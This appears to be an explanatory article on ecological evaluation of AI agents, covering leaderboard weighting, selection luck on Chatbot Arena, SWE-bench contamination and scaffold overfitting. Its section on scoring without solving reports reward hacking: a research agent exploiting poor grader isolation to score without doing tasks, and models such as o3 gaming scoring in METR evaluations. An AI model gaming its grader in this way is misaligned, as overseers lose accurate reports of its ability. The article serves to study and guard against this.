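# Testing AI Agents Across Changing Opponents, Tasks and Contexts

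## What is ecological evaluation, and how does it differ from a leaderboard?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program or rebooking a flight. Most agents today combine a large language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, prompts and a loop to act in. Developers and customers usually compare agents by their average score on a fixed set of tasks or against a fixed set of opponents. In ecological evaluation, the tester varies the opponents or partners, the tasks and the working conditions, and observes how an agent's performance and its rank among other agents change.

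### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. Because a model's output varies between runs, testers usually run several trials of each task. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, an agent receives a problem report from a popular Python project. It passes if its change to the code makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, includes longer technical jobs such as building a Linux kernel from source.

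A score on such a benchmark belongs to the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic points out. (Many engineers say "harness" for scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes continuing confusion over both words.)

A static leaderboard is a public ranking by aggregate score on a fixed set of tasks or opponents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) built a large one by testing nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, which took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. It used the same evaluation software throughout, which removes one source of spurious differences between models. This uniformity is the main attraction of a leaderboard because it makes the comparison fair, but it also ties the ranking to one set of conditions.

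### A score depends on its setting

An agent's score can be written as

V(agent; co-players, task, context).

Co-players are any other agents involved, whether opponents or partners, and many tasks have none. The task is what the agent has to do. The context is all the other conditions the agent works under, including the users, the tools and the data. A setting is one combination of co-players, task and context.

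A leaderboard reports a weighted mean of V over a fixed list of settings s₁ to sₙ:

L(agent) = w₁V(agent; s₁) + w₂V(agent; s₂) + … + wₙV(agent; sₙ),

where the weights w add up to 1. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey that began as a lecture in 2014, gives essentially this formula for average performance, with the weights as probabilities. Often nobody chooses the weights deliberately. If a benchmark happens to contain eighty tasks of one kind and ten each of two others, a plain average over tasks has weights of 80, 10 and 10 per cent.

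The ecology of an agent is the range of settings it may meet, together with how often each occurs. It supplies a set of weights too, but these differ from one user to the next and change over time. Ecological evaluation therefore keeps the separate values of V in view and asks how the ranking moves as the weights move. Two invented agents show how much can depend on this:

| Agent | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Mean, weights 80/10/10 | Mean, equal weights |
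|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Agent A ranks first on a leaderboard that weights three settings 80/10/10, but agent B ranks first if the weights are equal. A leads B by 0.15 in the first setting and trails by 0.30 in each of the others. If the first setting has weight w, A's overall lead is 0.15w − 0.30(1 − w), which is positive only when w exceeds two thirds. A user who encounters the first setting less than two thirds of the time should therefore prefer B.

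A reversal like this can happen only if each agent beats the other in at least one setting. If A had beaten B in all three, the leaderboard's order would have held under any weighting of those settings. A mean is also only one way to combine the results. Hernández-Orallo lists worst-case performance as another, and by that measure B wins, 0.70 to 0.40.

So far the table shows only uneven skill. A's developers may have built it for the first setting because their customers work there, in which case the 80/10/10 ranking is right for those customers. Local overfitting occurs when an agent improves on the settings that a leaderboard samples but the improvement does not carry over to other settings of the same skill, so identifying it depends on how the agent's scores changed. Suppose that an earlier version of A scored 0.70, 0.40 and 0.40, and that its developers then tuned it against the leaderboard.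 Its leaderboard mean rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but only its score in the first setting improved. This is local overfitting if the three settings test the same skill. If the earlier version had instead scored 0.70, 0.20 and 0.20, the tuning would have raised all three scores by the same amount. A's final row is identical in both cases, so a tester who has only that row cannot tell whether A was locally overfitted.

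Hernández-Orallo calls the general problem "evaluation overfitting" and links it to small, public problem sets. In the extreme case, known as the "big switch", the program recognises which problem it faces and returns a solution that its programmers stored in advance. Such a program could score perfectly on the benchmark and fail on every problem outside it.

### Brunswik and the sampling of situations

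The worry about testing in too narrow a range of settings is much older than language models. In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik criticized how his colleagues designed experiments. He argued that they took care to test enough people but picked the situations by hand. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) gives the example of a study of whether people can judge intelligence from photographs, which had 63 judges but only 12 faces. In another report, a whole crowd tried to tell a railroad president from a criminal, so the sample of people being judged was only two. Adding judges doesn't make up for having too few people to judge, just as running more trials of the same few tasks reveals little about an agent's performance on other tasks.

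Brunswik's remedy was "representative design", in which experimenters sample situations from the subject's environment as carefully as they sample subjects from a population. He suspected that sampling situations might even be more important, because individuals are probably more alike than situations are. *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design* (Wolf, 2005) describes the change as a quarter-turn of the data table. A conventional study has many people in the rows and a modest number of test situations in the columns, while Brunswik's design has many situations in the rows and few people, perhaps only one, in the columns.

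Brunswik tried this on the perception of size. A recorder stopped one university student at intervals in her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was attending to, and then measured it. Of the 174 situations this produced, he analysed the 93 where the measured length lay at right angles to her line of sight. Her estimates correlated with the true sizes at about 0.99. As he acknowledged, this somewhat overstates her accuracy, because the sizes ranged over a ratio of about 1 to 100,000, so even errors by a factor of three or four hardly lowered the correlation.

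The data were more instructive as a check on established laboratory findings. Weber's law, by which the smallest difference a person can detect grows in proportion to the quantity judged, held in the student's everyday surroundings. The vertical illusion, by which an upright line looks longer than a level one of the same length, did not appear. The data showed a slight trend the other way, though this result is weak because the sample included only 25 vertical lengths. Still, both effects had looked equally general in the laboratory. Brunswik conceded, however, that the study had taken an "almost inordinate amount of working time".

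He also described a case where the choice of situation mattered in practice. During the Second World War, medical examiners tested recruits' depth perception by having them line up rods, with nearly every cue to distance removed except the difference between the two eyes' views. The results did not correlate appreciably with how well flyers performed tasks such as landing an aeroplane. The test measured only the use of that one cue, but pilots have many others available when they land.

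### Two meanings of "ecological validity"

Brunswik also coined the term "ecological validity", which has since changed its meaning. He used it for the correlation between a cue and a property of the world. For example, he quoted preliminary figures from his student Stanford Seidner on cues to distance in photographs. An object's height in the picture correlated with its real distance at about 0.6, the number of items between two objects with their separation in depth at about 0.4, and brightness with distance at about 0.2. The samples were small, and Brunswik expected the numbers to change. Ecological validity in this sense describes an environment, so researchers can calculate it without testing anyone's perception.

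The psychologist Martin Orne later adapted the term to mean that experimental findings generalise outside the laboratory. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, defends both uses, arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. Writers on language models generally use the term in Orne's sense. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, defines ecological validity as how closely a benchmark setting reflects the complexity of actual use.

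Many authors leave the term "ecological validity" undefined. *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity* (Pinson, Janowski and Gross, 2025) examined 118 engineering papers with the phrase in their title or abstract. In 37% of them it never appeared in the body of the text, and a further 31% used it without a definition. The paper recommends dropping the term because it conflates how realistic a method is with how widely its results apply. This objection also applies to agent evaluation, since a realistic simulation of a customer-service desk may not predict how agents will rank at a real one. Whether it does is a question of predictive validity, on which recent work disagrees. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that rankings from aggregate scores do not transfer, while *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that rankings stay much more stable than the scores themselves.

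"Ecological evaluation" is not a standardised term either. It is a convenient name for related work in psychology, evolutionary game theory, multi-agent learning and the testing of language-model agents. Ge and Cheng (2026), in *Neuroevolution Arena*, use the phrase more literally, for a simulation in which small neural networks compete for space and energy on a grid. After training, they froze the networks and let them compete, so the networks no longer learned but the population around them kept changing. The training methods with the highest recorded fitness did not consistently have an advantage in these contests, and the winners of six-way matches varied with the starting conditions and with which saved networks were used. The study had only three training runs per condition, so it is better evidence that such rankings can be unstable than of how unstable they usually are.

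### What can shift: co-players, tasks and context

Each of the three terms after the semicolon in V can change while the others stay fixed, and each raises its own difficulties.

Co-players matter most obviously in games. Hernández-Orallo calls the testing of systems against one another "peer confrontation" and says its main problem is that results are relative to the opponents. Each opponent is in effect a test problem, so in a one-against-one contest among n systems, each system faces n − 1 problems. Games for larger groups allow many more combinations. He reports an experiment in which 2,000 agent policies each met 50 different teams. A second round, with the eight best agents from the first, produced a lower average reward and a wider spread of results, which he attributes to the opponents. Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the early 1980s are the best-known demonstration that a strategy's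 success depends on who else has entered. An Elo rating, which condenses an agent's wins and losses into one number, also depends on the particular pool of opponents.

Developers can also overfit to familiar opponents. For example, a developer could tune a draughts program specifically to play Chinook, the program famous for its perfect play. If organisers of annual competitions keep past entrants in the pool, they can measure progress from year to year, but new entrants may then specialise in beating old and weak systems.

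When tasks shift, the agent needs the same skill but faces different problems. An agent that has done well at fixing bugs in popular Python projects may next have to fix a company's private code, which has different conventions and no public discussion of its bugs. This kind of shift is closest to Brunswik's concern with sampling. Testing on new tasks from the same source can miss it if the source is narrow.

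Context can change while the task stays word for word the same. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface (API), which benchmark testers normally use, and through the public chat websites. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was comparable to the difference between the successive versions GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The providers do not reveal exactly which version of a model answers on the website, so part of the gap may come from comparing different versions. Wang and colleagues separate context from task and from content, the input a model receives. Their scheme suits tests of a single system, where content and task together make up the problem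 and there are no co-players to vary.

Whether a new scaffold counts as a new context or a new agent depends on what the tester wants to compare. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, the difference supports a conclusion about the models, but only in that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold optimised for it, the scores compare two complete systems and do not show how much either model contributed. To test robustness, the tester keeps the candidate fixed and varies external conditions declared in advance. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state which components belong to the candidate before choosing what to hold constant.

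Varying one thing at a time lets the tester know what caused a change in the score. Brunswik would have objected that it also separates things that go together outside the laboratory. Harder tasks may tend to come with messier data, or stronger opponents with higher stakes, and an agent that copes with each change alone may still fail when they occur together. A full test across an agent's ecology therefore needs both controlled changes, to find the cause of a failure, and sampled combinations, to estimate how often it will occur.

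## How do agents come to fit the leaderboard instead of the skill?

Developers can raise an agent's leaderboard score in at least four ways without making it more skilful. They can test many variants and publish the luckiest, train the model on the test or on material like it, tune the scaffold to the listed tasks, or leave the agent free to collect points without solving the tasks. Most of this can happen without intent to cheat.

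Suppose a developer changes an agent and its leaderboard score rises by ΔL. A tester could measure the effect of the same change on a held-out set of the same kind: tasks from the same source, with the same scoring, that nobody used while building or choosing the agent. Call the gain there ΔH. The tester could also measure the gain in different settings that call for the same skill, ΔD. The leaderboard gain then splits into three parts:

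ΔL = (ΔL − ΔH) + (ΔH − ΔD) + ΔD.

The first bracket contains whatever is specific to the listed tasks, including luck. The second contains whatever carries over to other tasks from the same source but not beyond it. Local overfitting can lie in either bracket, but a held-out set from the same source can detect it only in the first.

### Publishing the luckiest variant

A score on a finite number of tasks or votes is an estimate of the agent's true level, and its standard error, σ, measures how far such estimates typically fall from that level. Suppose a developer tests n variants that all have the same true level μ and publishes the highest score. Each measured score is μ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

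The highest error stays below z standard errors only if all n errors do. The probability of that is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single error stays below z. For n = 27 this equals one half at about z = 1.95, so the published score has an even chance of exceeding the true level by more than 1.95 standard errors. The average excess is

E[highest score] − μ = σ ∫ z · nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz ≈ 2.0σ for n = 27,

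where φ is the normal density, the familiar bell curve. For two variants the excess is 0.56σ, for ten 1.54σ and for fifty 2.25σ. The first few extra tries therefore bring most of the benefit, even though no variant is any better than the others.

Assuming that errors are independent tends to overstate the excess, because variants of one model often get the same questions wrong, and an error they all share cannot raise one above the others. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) trained five variants of a small Qwen model. The variants' overall scores correlated at 0.46 when individual questions were the unit of sampling, but at 0.92 when whole subjects were the unit for one of the two benchmarks. With 27 variants, those correlations would reduce the excess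 from 2.0σ to about 1.5σ and 0.6σ, respectively. Outsiders can rarely observe the correlation or the number of variants.

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks chat models instead of agents with scaffolds, but selection works the same way for both. Its operators turn the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings, one number per model, fitted to predict which model wins. The audit combined several sources covering two million of these contests and 243 models. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. Providers did not have to publish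 the scores of variants they dropped. According to the conference version of the study, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

Singh and colleagues tried the strategy themselves. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

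The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best result exploits the same noise. The intervals extended roughly 20 points either side. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points from chance alone at that number of votes.

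Arena's better argument is that the gain fades. Votes cast after a developer has chosen a variant did not influence the choice, so they pull an inflated rating back towards the true one. Arena's operators put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and falling from there. They also objected that a simulation by Singh and colleagues, which estimated much larger gains, depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. The simulation does look like weak evidence, since Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. When the variants differ in true strength, some of the simulated gain is also real, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good.

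The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could test privately. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025. It nevertheless promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

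Fresh votes are a held-out set of the same kind, and they are enough to deal with pure selection luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, demonstrated this on 14 benchmarks by randomly splitting each one's tasks in half, ranking the entries on one half and rescoring them on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. The bias is smaller on full-length benchmarks because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

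For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimated that the two leaders' tied score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The standard error of a 79.2% score on the benchmark's 500 tasks is about 1.8 points, so the estimated bias is about half a standard error, compared with two in the idealised calculation. It is smaller partly because all the entries attempt the same tasks, which correlates their errors, and most of the 173 entries were too far behind to win by luck.

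Xu and colleagues point out that keeping a benchmark private doesn't prevent this bias, because the bias comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. The tester has to score the winner again on tasks that weren't used to select it.

Hidden selection also matters less often than one might expect, because many leads are already too small to show that one model is better. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring entries from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In 391 of them, the lead lacked statistical support even assuming the developer had tested only one variant.

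### Training on the test, or on material like it

New votes can't show that developers have fitted a model to the voters. If Arena's visitors like a certain style of answer, the next thousand visitors will probably like it too. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard separately. The gain from fitting a model to the voters is real on Arena, and it belongs in the second bracket of the formula.

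Arena has since tightened its rules, and its policy as updated on 30 April 2026 requires a provider to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. The rule keeps the leaderboard entry matched to the released model, but a developer can still fit that model to the voters.

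Such fitting requires data, and providers receive very different amounts of it. When a model takes part in a contest, its provider can often see the prompt. From each provider's share of contests, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. Arena disputed the paper's figure for open models, putting their share at 40.9% rather than about 9%. Most of the difference comes from definitions, because the 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's own total to 38.6%. Arena also said that it deliberately shows the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience.

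Developers who have past prompts have an advantage because visitors repeat some of them, although a changing stream of prompts is still harder to memorise than a fixed list. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

To estimate how large this advantage could be, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same training budget but with Arena data as 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

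Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set with an AI judge and no human votes, so the 112% gain is not a direct measure of performance on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation across many models does not guarantee that a gain from one kind of training will carry over in full, especially if the training teaches a style that the AI judge rates highly, so the size of the gain on the live leaderboard remains uncertain.

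The comparison with MMLU is also limited, because it shows that the extra data did not improve academic knowledge, but answering open-ended requests well is a different skill from picking the right option in an exam. A better test of local overfitting would use open-ended requests from people who don't visit Arena, such as employees using a chatbot at work. Testing on more Arena prompts would show a gain whether or not the model had also improved for those people.

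A model that was trained on a test task and its solution can reproduce the solution without being able to work it out. SWE-bench Verified is exposed to this problem because its tasks come from 12 public Python projects, whose code, bug reports and fixes are all online. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers vet 1,699 older problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it.

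OpenAI gave two reasons, the first of which was flawed tests. Its reviewers examined 138 problems and judged that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Some tests required a particular detail, such as a function name, that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. The 138 were the problems that OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not consistently solved over 64 runs, so problems with faulty tests are bound to be overrepresented among them. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and did not cover the other 362 problems.

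Even 16% matters near the top of the ranking. An agent that solved every other problem but none of those 82 would score 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so agents could gain less than three more points without passing any of those 82.

The second reason was contamination, the usual term for test material in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI published examples instead of a count, so this evidence shows that the models had seen some of the test but not how many points this added to their scores.

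More tellingly, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning included the fact that the project had introduced this parameter around that version. The two faults reinforce each other here, because a test that requires an unstated detail is easier to pass for a model that remembers the project's history. If memory accounted for all 31 solutions, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, though some may have been good guesses.

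New problems of the same kind would expose this memorising, if they are newer than the models' training data. Holding back older problems from the same 12 projects would not be enough, because their fixes are also public. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

### Tuning the scaffold

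An agent can also come to fit a benchmark while its underlying model stays the same. Several programs now automatically improve the scaffold, which is the prompts and code around the model. They run the agent on a set of tasks, propose a change to the scaffold, and keep the change if the score goes up. Because they choose among many candidates using noisy scores, the selected candidate's score is partly luck here too. A more specific danger is that the optimiser writes hints about particular tasks into the scaffold.

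Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested for this by adding tasks after tuning. They used Terminal-Bench 2.0 and gave every agent the same model, GPT-5.5. Each optimiser could run the agent 200 times on 12 hard tasks. They then tested the tuned agents on those 12 tasks and 10 new hard ones, with two trials per task.

The three optimisers differ in what they can change. GEPA, in the form the study could use, rewrites only the prompt, using written reflections on what went wrong in earlier runs. Meta Harness has a coding agent edit the scaffold's code. RELAI-VCL can change prompts, tools or code, but it rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. The table shows the pass rates after this first round of tuning, with the last column calculated from the other two.

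| Agent | 12 tasks used for tuning | All 22 tasks | 10 added tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% |

All three optimisers appear to help on the tasks they trained on, and a leaderboard with only those tasks would rank GEPA above Meta Harness. On the added tasks, GEPA scores lowest, below even the untuned agent. Its ΔL is about +8 points and its ΔH is −15, so its gain did not carry over to new tasks from the same benchmark. Meta Harness gained only 4 points on the training tasks but 20 on the added ones.

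These percentages come from very few trials. With 10 tasks and two trials each, GEPA's drop from 50% to 35% means 7 passes instead of 10, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Its gain on the first 12 tasks was from 15 passes to 17. GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting than its scores. It grew from 5 lines to 103 during the first round, and the additions were named lessons from individual tasks. Meta Harness made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished.

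Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi then gave each optimiser another 200 runs on all 22 tasks. GEPA's agent recovered to 72.7%, Meta Harness's fell to 59.1% and RELAI-VCL's rose to 77.3%. GEPA's recovery is hard to interpret because its prompt had grown to 195 lines and the study had no third group of tasks for testing whether the new lessons applied to anything else. Another reason to treat the ranking as provisional is that all three researchers work at RELAI, which makes the winning optimiser. They attribute RELAI-VCL's success to its rule against breaking tasks that already work, but the optimisers also differed in other ways, including which parts of the scaffold they could change.

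A held-out set of similar tasks is a suitable check for hints about particular tasks, and this study comes close to having one. The added tasks came from the same benchmark and had the same difficulty label, but allowed agents up to 30 minutes instead of 15. Such a set would still miss any tuning to features that all Terminal-Bench tasks share. For instance, an agent could learn to work towards automated checks, which would help on every task in the benchmark but perhaps not at all for a user who has no such checks. Detecting this requires a different setting, in which someone judges the finished work by other means.

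### Scoring without solving

In the other three mechanisms, the agent still has to produce something that passes as a solution. But an agent benchmark is also software, and an agent that can run commands may be able to affect how that software awards points. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

In April 2026, a team led by Hao Wang at the University of California, Berkeley published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team built an agent solely to obtain points. The agent solved no tasks on any of the benchmarks, but it scored 100% on five and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer.

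The Berkeley team traced the problem to poor isolation, meaning the benchmarks did not adequately separate the agent from the system that evaluated it. An agent may be able to exploit the same weakness on every task, whereas an occasional faulty test marks only one answer wrongly.

The audit shows that an agent could score highly without any skill. But the team built its agent to do this, so the result is not evidence that agents on the public leaderboards did the same. Ordinary models do sometimes game the scoring, though. Buntz cites a 2025 finding by METR, an independent tester of AI models, that models of that period, such as OpenAI's o3, did so in some of METR's evaluations. On certain tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked, this happened in every run. Training may make such behaviour more common if it rewards models for points gained this way.

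A held-out set of the same kind would not reveal this problem, because the new tasks would run in the same environment under the same scoring software. An agent that had exploited a weakness on the old tasks could exploit it again, and ΔH would be as large as ΔL. The tester has to change the context while keeping the tasks the same, for example by scoring the finished work on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. People can also read the records of the agent's actions. An easy first check is to run an agent that makes no attempt at the tasks, because any points it receives must come from a fault in the benchmark.

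Testers can also look for weaknesses before any agent runs. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditing tool that found 219 flaws of eight recurring types in ten popular agent benchmarks. The tool can also propose repairs and then attack the repaired version. In benchmarks whose basic design had no fatal flaw, repeating this process cut the share of exploitable tasks from 100% to under 10%. The remainder is still large compared with the margins at the top of a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified in 2025, a typical new record beat the previous one by 0.8 points.

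## How far do leaderboard rankings hold in other settings?

A customer who chooses the top agent on a leaderboard expects it to be the best choice in their own setting too. It may well score lower there and still be the best choice. If three agents score 80%, 70% and 60% on a benchmark and all do 20 points worse on the customer's own work, the first is still the best of the three. The choice is wrong only if the order changes. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, and some of the evidence they cite concerns falling scores rather than changes in order.

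### Measuring agreement between rankings

A rank correlation expresses how far two rankings agree, as a number from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's ρ uses the distance each agent moves. If d is the difference between an agent's places in the two rankings and n is the number of agents, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's τ is the share of agent pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so τ = 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

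If the first of five agents falls to last place and the other four keep their order, Spearman's ρ is 0 and Kendall's τ is 0.2. But if the top two of 20 agents change places, ρ is 0.998. The correlation can therefore be high even when the top agent changes, which is the only change that matters to a customer who always buys the top agent.

### The case against stable rankings

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* centres on predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks in the settings a leaderboard tests and their ranks in other settings. Its main evidence comes from a 2025 competition in which agents handled maintenance problems for industrial equipment such as chillers. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Dhaval Patel of IBM is the lead author of both papers.

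Every team used the same model, Llama-3-70B. Teams could change the prompts that produced a plan in the planning track and the code that carried it out in the execution track, with the other part fixed in each case. Teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios as they worked. The organisers then took each team's entry that scored best on these and ran it on 11 hidden scenarios involving new types of equipment.

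| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation (ρ), public to hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval for ρ | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

Scores in the planning track fell by 11 points from the public evaluation to the hidden one, but the teams stayed in partly the same order. In the execution track, the average score hardly changed, but the public ranking did not usefully predict the hidden one. The public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. With 11 scenarios, that is three fewer successes for the leader and two more for each of the other two teams.

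The execution result is strong evidence that the public ranking was a poor guide in this contest, since even the top of the interval is only 0.45. It does not reveal why. The teams' real strengths may have changed with the equipment, or 11 scenarios may have been too few to measure those strengths in the first place. Measurement error lowers a correlation roughly as follows:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁r₂),

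where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, meaning the share of the variance in each that reflects real differences between teams. Suppose the teams' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A score near 55% on 11 independent scenarios has a standard error of about 15 points, so the reliability is 10²/(10² + 15²), or 0.31. Even if the true order were exactly the same on both sets, the expected correlation would be only about 0.31, and with 13 teams a result of −0.13 would be unremarkable. The 10 points are an assumption, but large real differences seem unlikely among entries that share a model and a planning prompt.

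*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examines how reliably small sets of benchmark questions rank models. With ten questions from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, all but one of the methods for choosing questions could reliably rank two models only if their accuracy differed by almost 15 points or more.

The competition's final ranking also depended on the scoring formula, even when the scenarios stayed the same. One part of the formula had a nominal weight of 10%, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it contributed almost nothing. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of the scale for this part and the weights of the two tracks, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

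### Three proposed tests, not yet run

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes three tests of predictive validity. The mildest splits a benchmark at random, keeping the mix of task types the same in both parts, and compares how agents rank on each. The two parts are so alike that similar rankings would be only weak evidence of predictive validity, but very different rankings would be strong evidence against it. A harder test ranks agents on five of the benchmark's six task groups and compares that ranking with their ranking on the sixth, repeating this with each group left out in turn. This is like ranking agents on chillers and then using them on hydraulic pumps.

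The third test rewords the tasks by paraphrasing requests, renaming equipment, expressing dates differently or adding irrelevant details. An agent that could do the original task should also be able to do the reworded one. The rewording must not change the task, but one of the paper's examples might. It replaces "last week" with "two weeks ago to one week ago", which changes the data requested if "last week" means the past seven days.

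The paper also makes predictions whose failure would refute its position. For example, it predicts a correlation below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests, and that one of the top three agents will drop out of the top five in at least 10% of splits. It reports no new experiments and describes the existing evidence as too thin to confirm its position. The interval for the planning track extends just past the 0.85 threshold.

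Its proposed replacement for the average score is equally untested. For an agent c, the predictive-validity score is

PV(c) = α · (mean score) − β · (spread of ranks across the three tests) − γ · (spread of scores across scenarios).

The researchers would choose the weights α, β and γ so that the resulting order best matches the orders in the two harder tests. This is partly circular, because the second term already contains the agents' ranks in those tests. The second term also penalises an agent as much for rising in a new setting as for falling. It is measured in rank places, while the mean score is a fraction of tasks solved. The weights would therefore have to correct for a difference in scale like the one that caused problems in the competition's formula.

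Some of the paper's other evidence is about scores, not rankings. In one study it cites, the pass rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors. A customer with motors would want to know this, but it would affect which agent to buy only if some agents fell further than others.

A more relevant project, Exgentic, tested general-purpose agents on six dissimilar benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports that the rank correlations between those benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. At the low end, an agent's rank on one benchmark would be a poor guide to its rank on another. But the benchmarks may simply require different skills, so a low correlation is not necessarily evidence of local overfitting.

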